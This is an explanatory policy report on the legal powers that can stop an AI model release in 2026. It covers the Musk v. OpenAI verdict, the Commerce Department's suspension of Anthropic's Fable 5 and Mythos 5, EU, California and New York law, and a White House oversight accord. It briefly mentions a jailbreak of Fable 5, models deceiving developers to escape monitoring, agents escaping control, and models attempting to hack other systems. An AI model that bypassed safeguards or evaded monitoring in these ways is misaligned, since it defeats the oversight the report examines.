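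A charitable trust can arise when a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. A donor who can prove such terms may have a right to sue that the general public lacks. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

Musk asked for about $134 billion in damages to fund OpenAI's charitable work. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. None of these remedies would have given him a say over a particular model, though a return to nonprofit status would have changed who made later decisions.

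On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial in Oakland. They found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third.

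The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had breached the nonprofit's mission. Neither OpenAI nor Musk can cite the case as settling whether the restructuring was proper or whether anyone looted a charity.

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but there appears to be no public confirmation that he has filed. His company xAI has appealed to the same court in a separate case accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. In an appeal over the nonprofit, Musk would first have to overturn the finding on timing, which the judge said substantial evidence supported. If he succeeded, the court would probably order another trial rather than rule on the mission.

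Future donors could avoid Musk's problem by suing promptly. If the nonprofit gave up its Class N stock in 2028, a donor might argue that this was a new breach with a new deadline. But few people gave OpenAI money on terms a court would enforce, and most of its later funding came from investors, who expected a return. Anyone rich enough to bring such a case may also have other motives. OpenAI's lead lawyer called Musk's suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, an accusation that is hard to dismiss because Musk controls xAI. The trial was still useful to the public because it produced Kolter's testimony about the delayed models and documents about Altman's protection from dismissal.

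### The order that stopped Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that seemed to rule out federal control over releases. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) directs federal agencies to design a voluntary review. Developers can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government and developer can choose together. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

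Ten days later, and three days after Claude Fable 5 became public, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to separate customers by nationality.

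The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found the jailbreak and that the government thought it could give Fable users the abilities of the more restricted Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but outsiders can't judge who was right because the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

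The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is close to the kind of approval Trump's order had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

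Export controls normally restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and lawyers questioned whether the controls can cover access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anthropic complied with the order and then negotiated, so no court had to decide. Another developer might challenge such an order, but it would risk offending a government that is a large customer and, in this case, also the regulator.

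OpenAI was affected too. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

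The government could presumably use the same export-control power to halt an OpenAI model without persuading the nonprofit's committee or its board. But it would act for its own reasons, which in June concerned national security. Export controls would be poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that harmed teenagers' mental health, and they wouldn't help if the committee wanted to withhold a model that the Pentagon wanted to use.

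The voluntary review is also hard for outsiders to assess. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish its framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process for giving the government early access to frontier models.

### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Commission has a clearer legal basis for stopping a model than the Commerce Department had in June. The table compares the main public powers that can affect a release.

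| Power | Can it stop a release? | What else can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Demand documents, test models and impose fines |
| US Commerce Department, under export controls | It has done so once, but no court has ruled on the method | Set conditions for restoring access |
| California's SB 53 | No | Require disclosure and punish violations |
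| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Require disclosure and punish violations |
| White House accord | No | Nothing legally enforceable |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

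OpenAI does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so the Commission has to find a problem and build a case, often after the release. An order would apply only in the EU, so Americans could keep using the model. If OpenAI had published the weights, withdrawing the model would do little even in Europe.

**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as OpenAI launching a model without the required report. The Act does not let him reject a report because the model seems too dangerous.

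The Act defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only in some circumstances. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, which may help explain why Bonta used older, broader laws on nuisance and unfair competition.

California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but research alone would not give anyone the legal power to use one.

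New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

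The deleted ban would have been the strongest state power over releases, but it would have been hard to apply because a developer and a regulator can disagree in good faith about whether a risk is unreasonable. The developer would have had to decide this before launch, and the state could have sued if the developer decided wrongly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

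1. controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The accord is voluntary and does not let the government, the auditor or the committee stop a release. A company could give its committee that power, as OpenAI's nonprofit already has. A committee that can only ask for repairs might delay a launch if management agrees to make them first. Otherwise, it will need the full board's support.

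Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a large gap because it does not say who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but her description of the gap seems right. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also says that the accord sets no common testing method and that the government does not appoint the auditor.

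On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

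Breaking the accord carries no penalty of its own, but a company that lies about following it might still face one. Bonta's suit treats OpenAI's public promises about safety and security as deceptive business practices. He could make a similar argument against a company that claimed an independent auditor had checked its controls when the auditor had seen only a small part of them, though probably after the model was already on sale.
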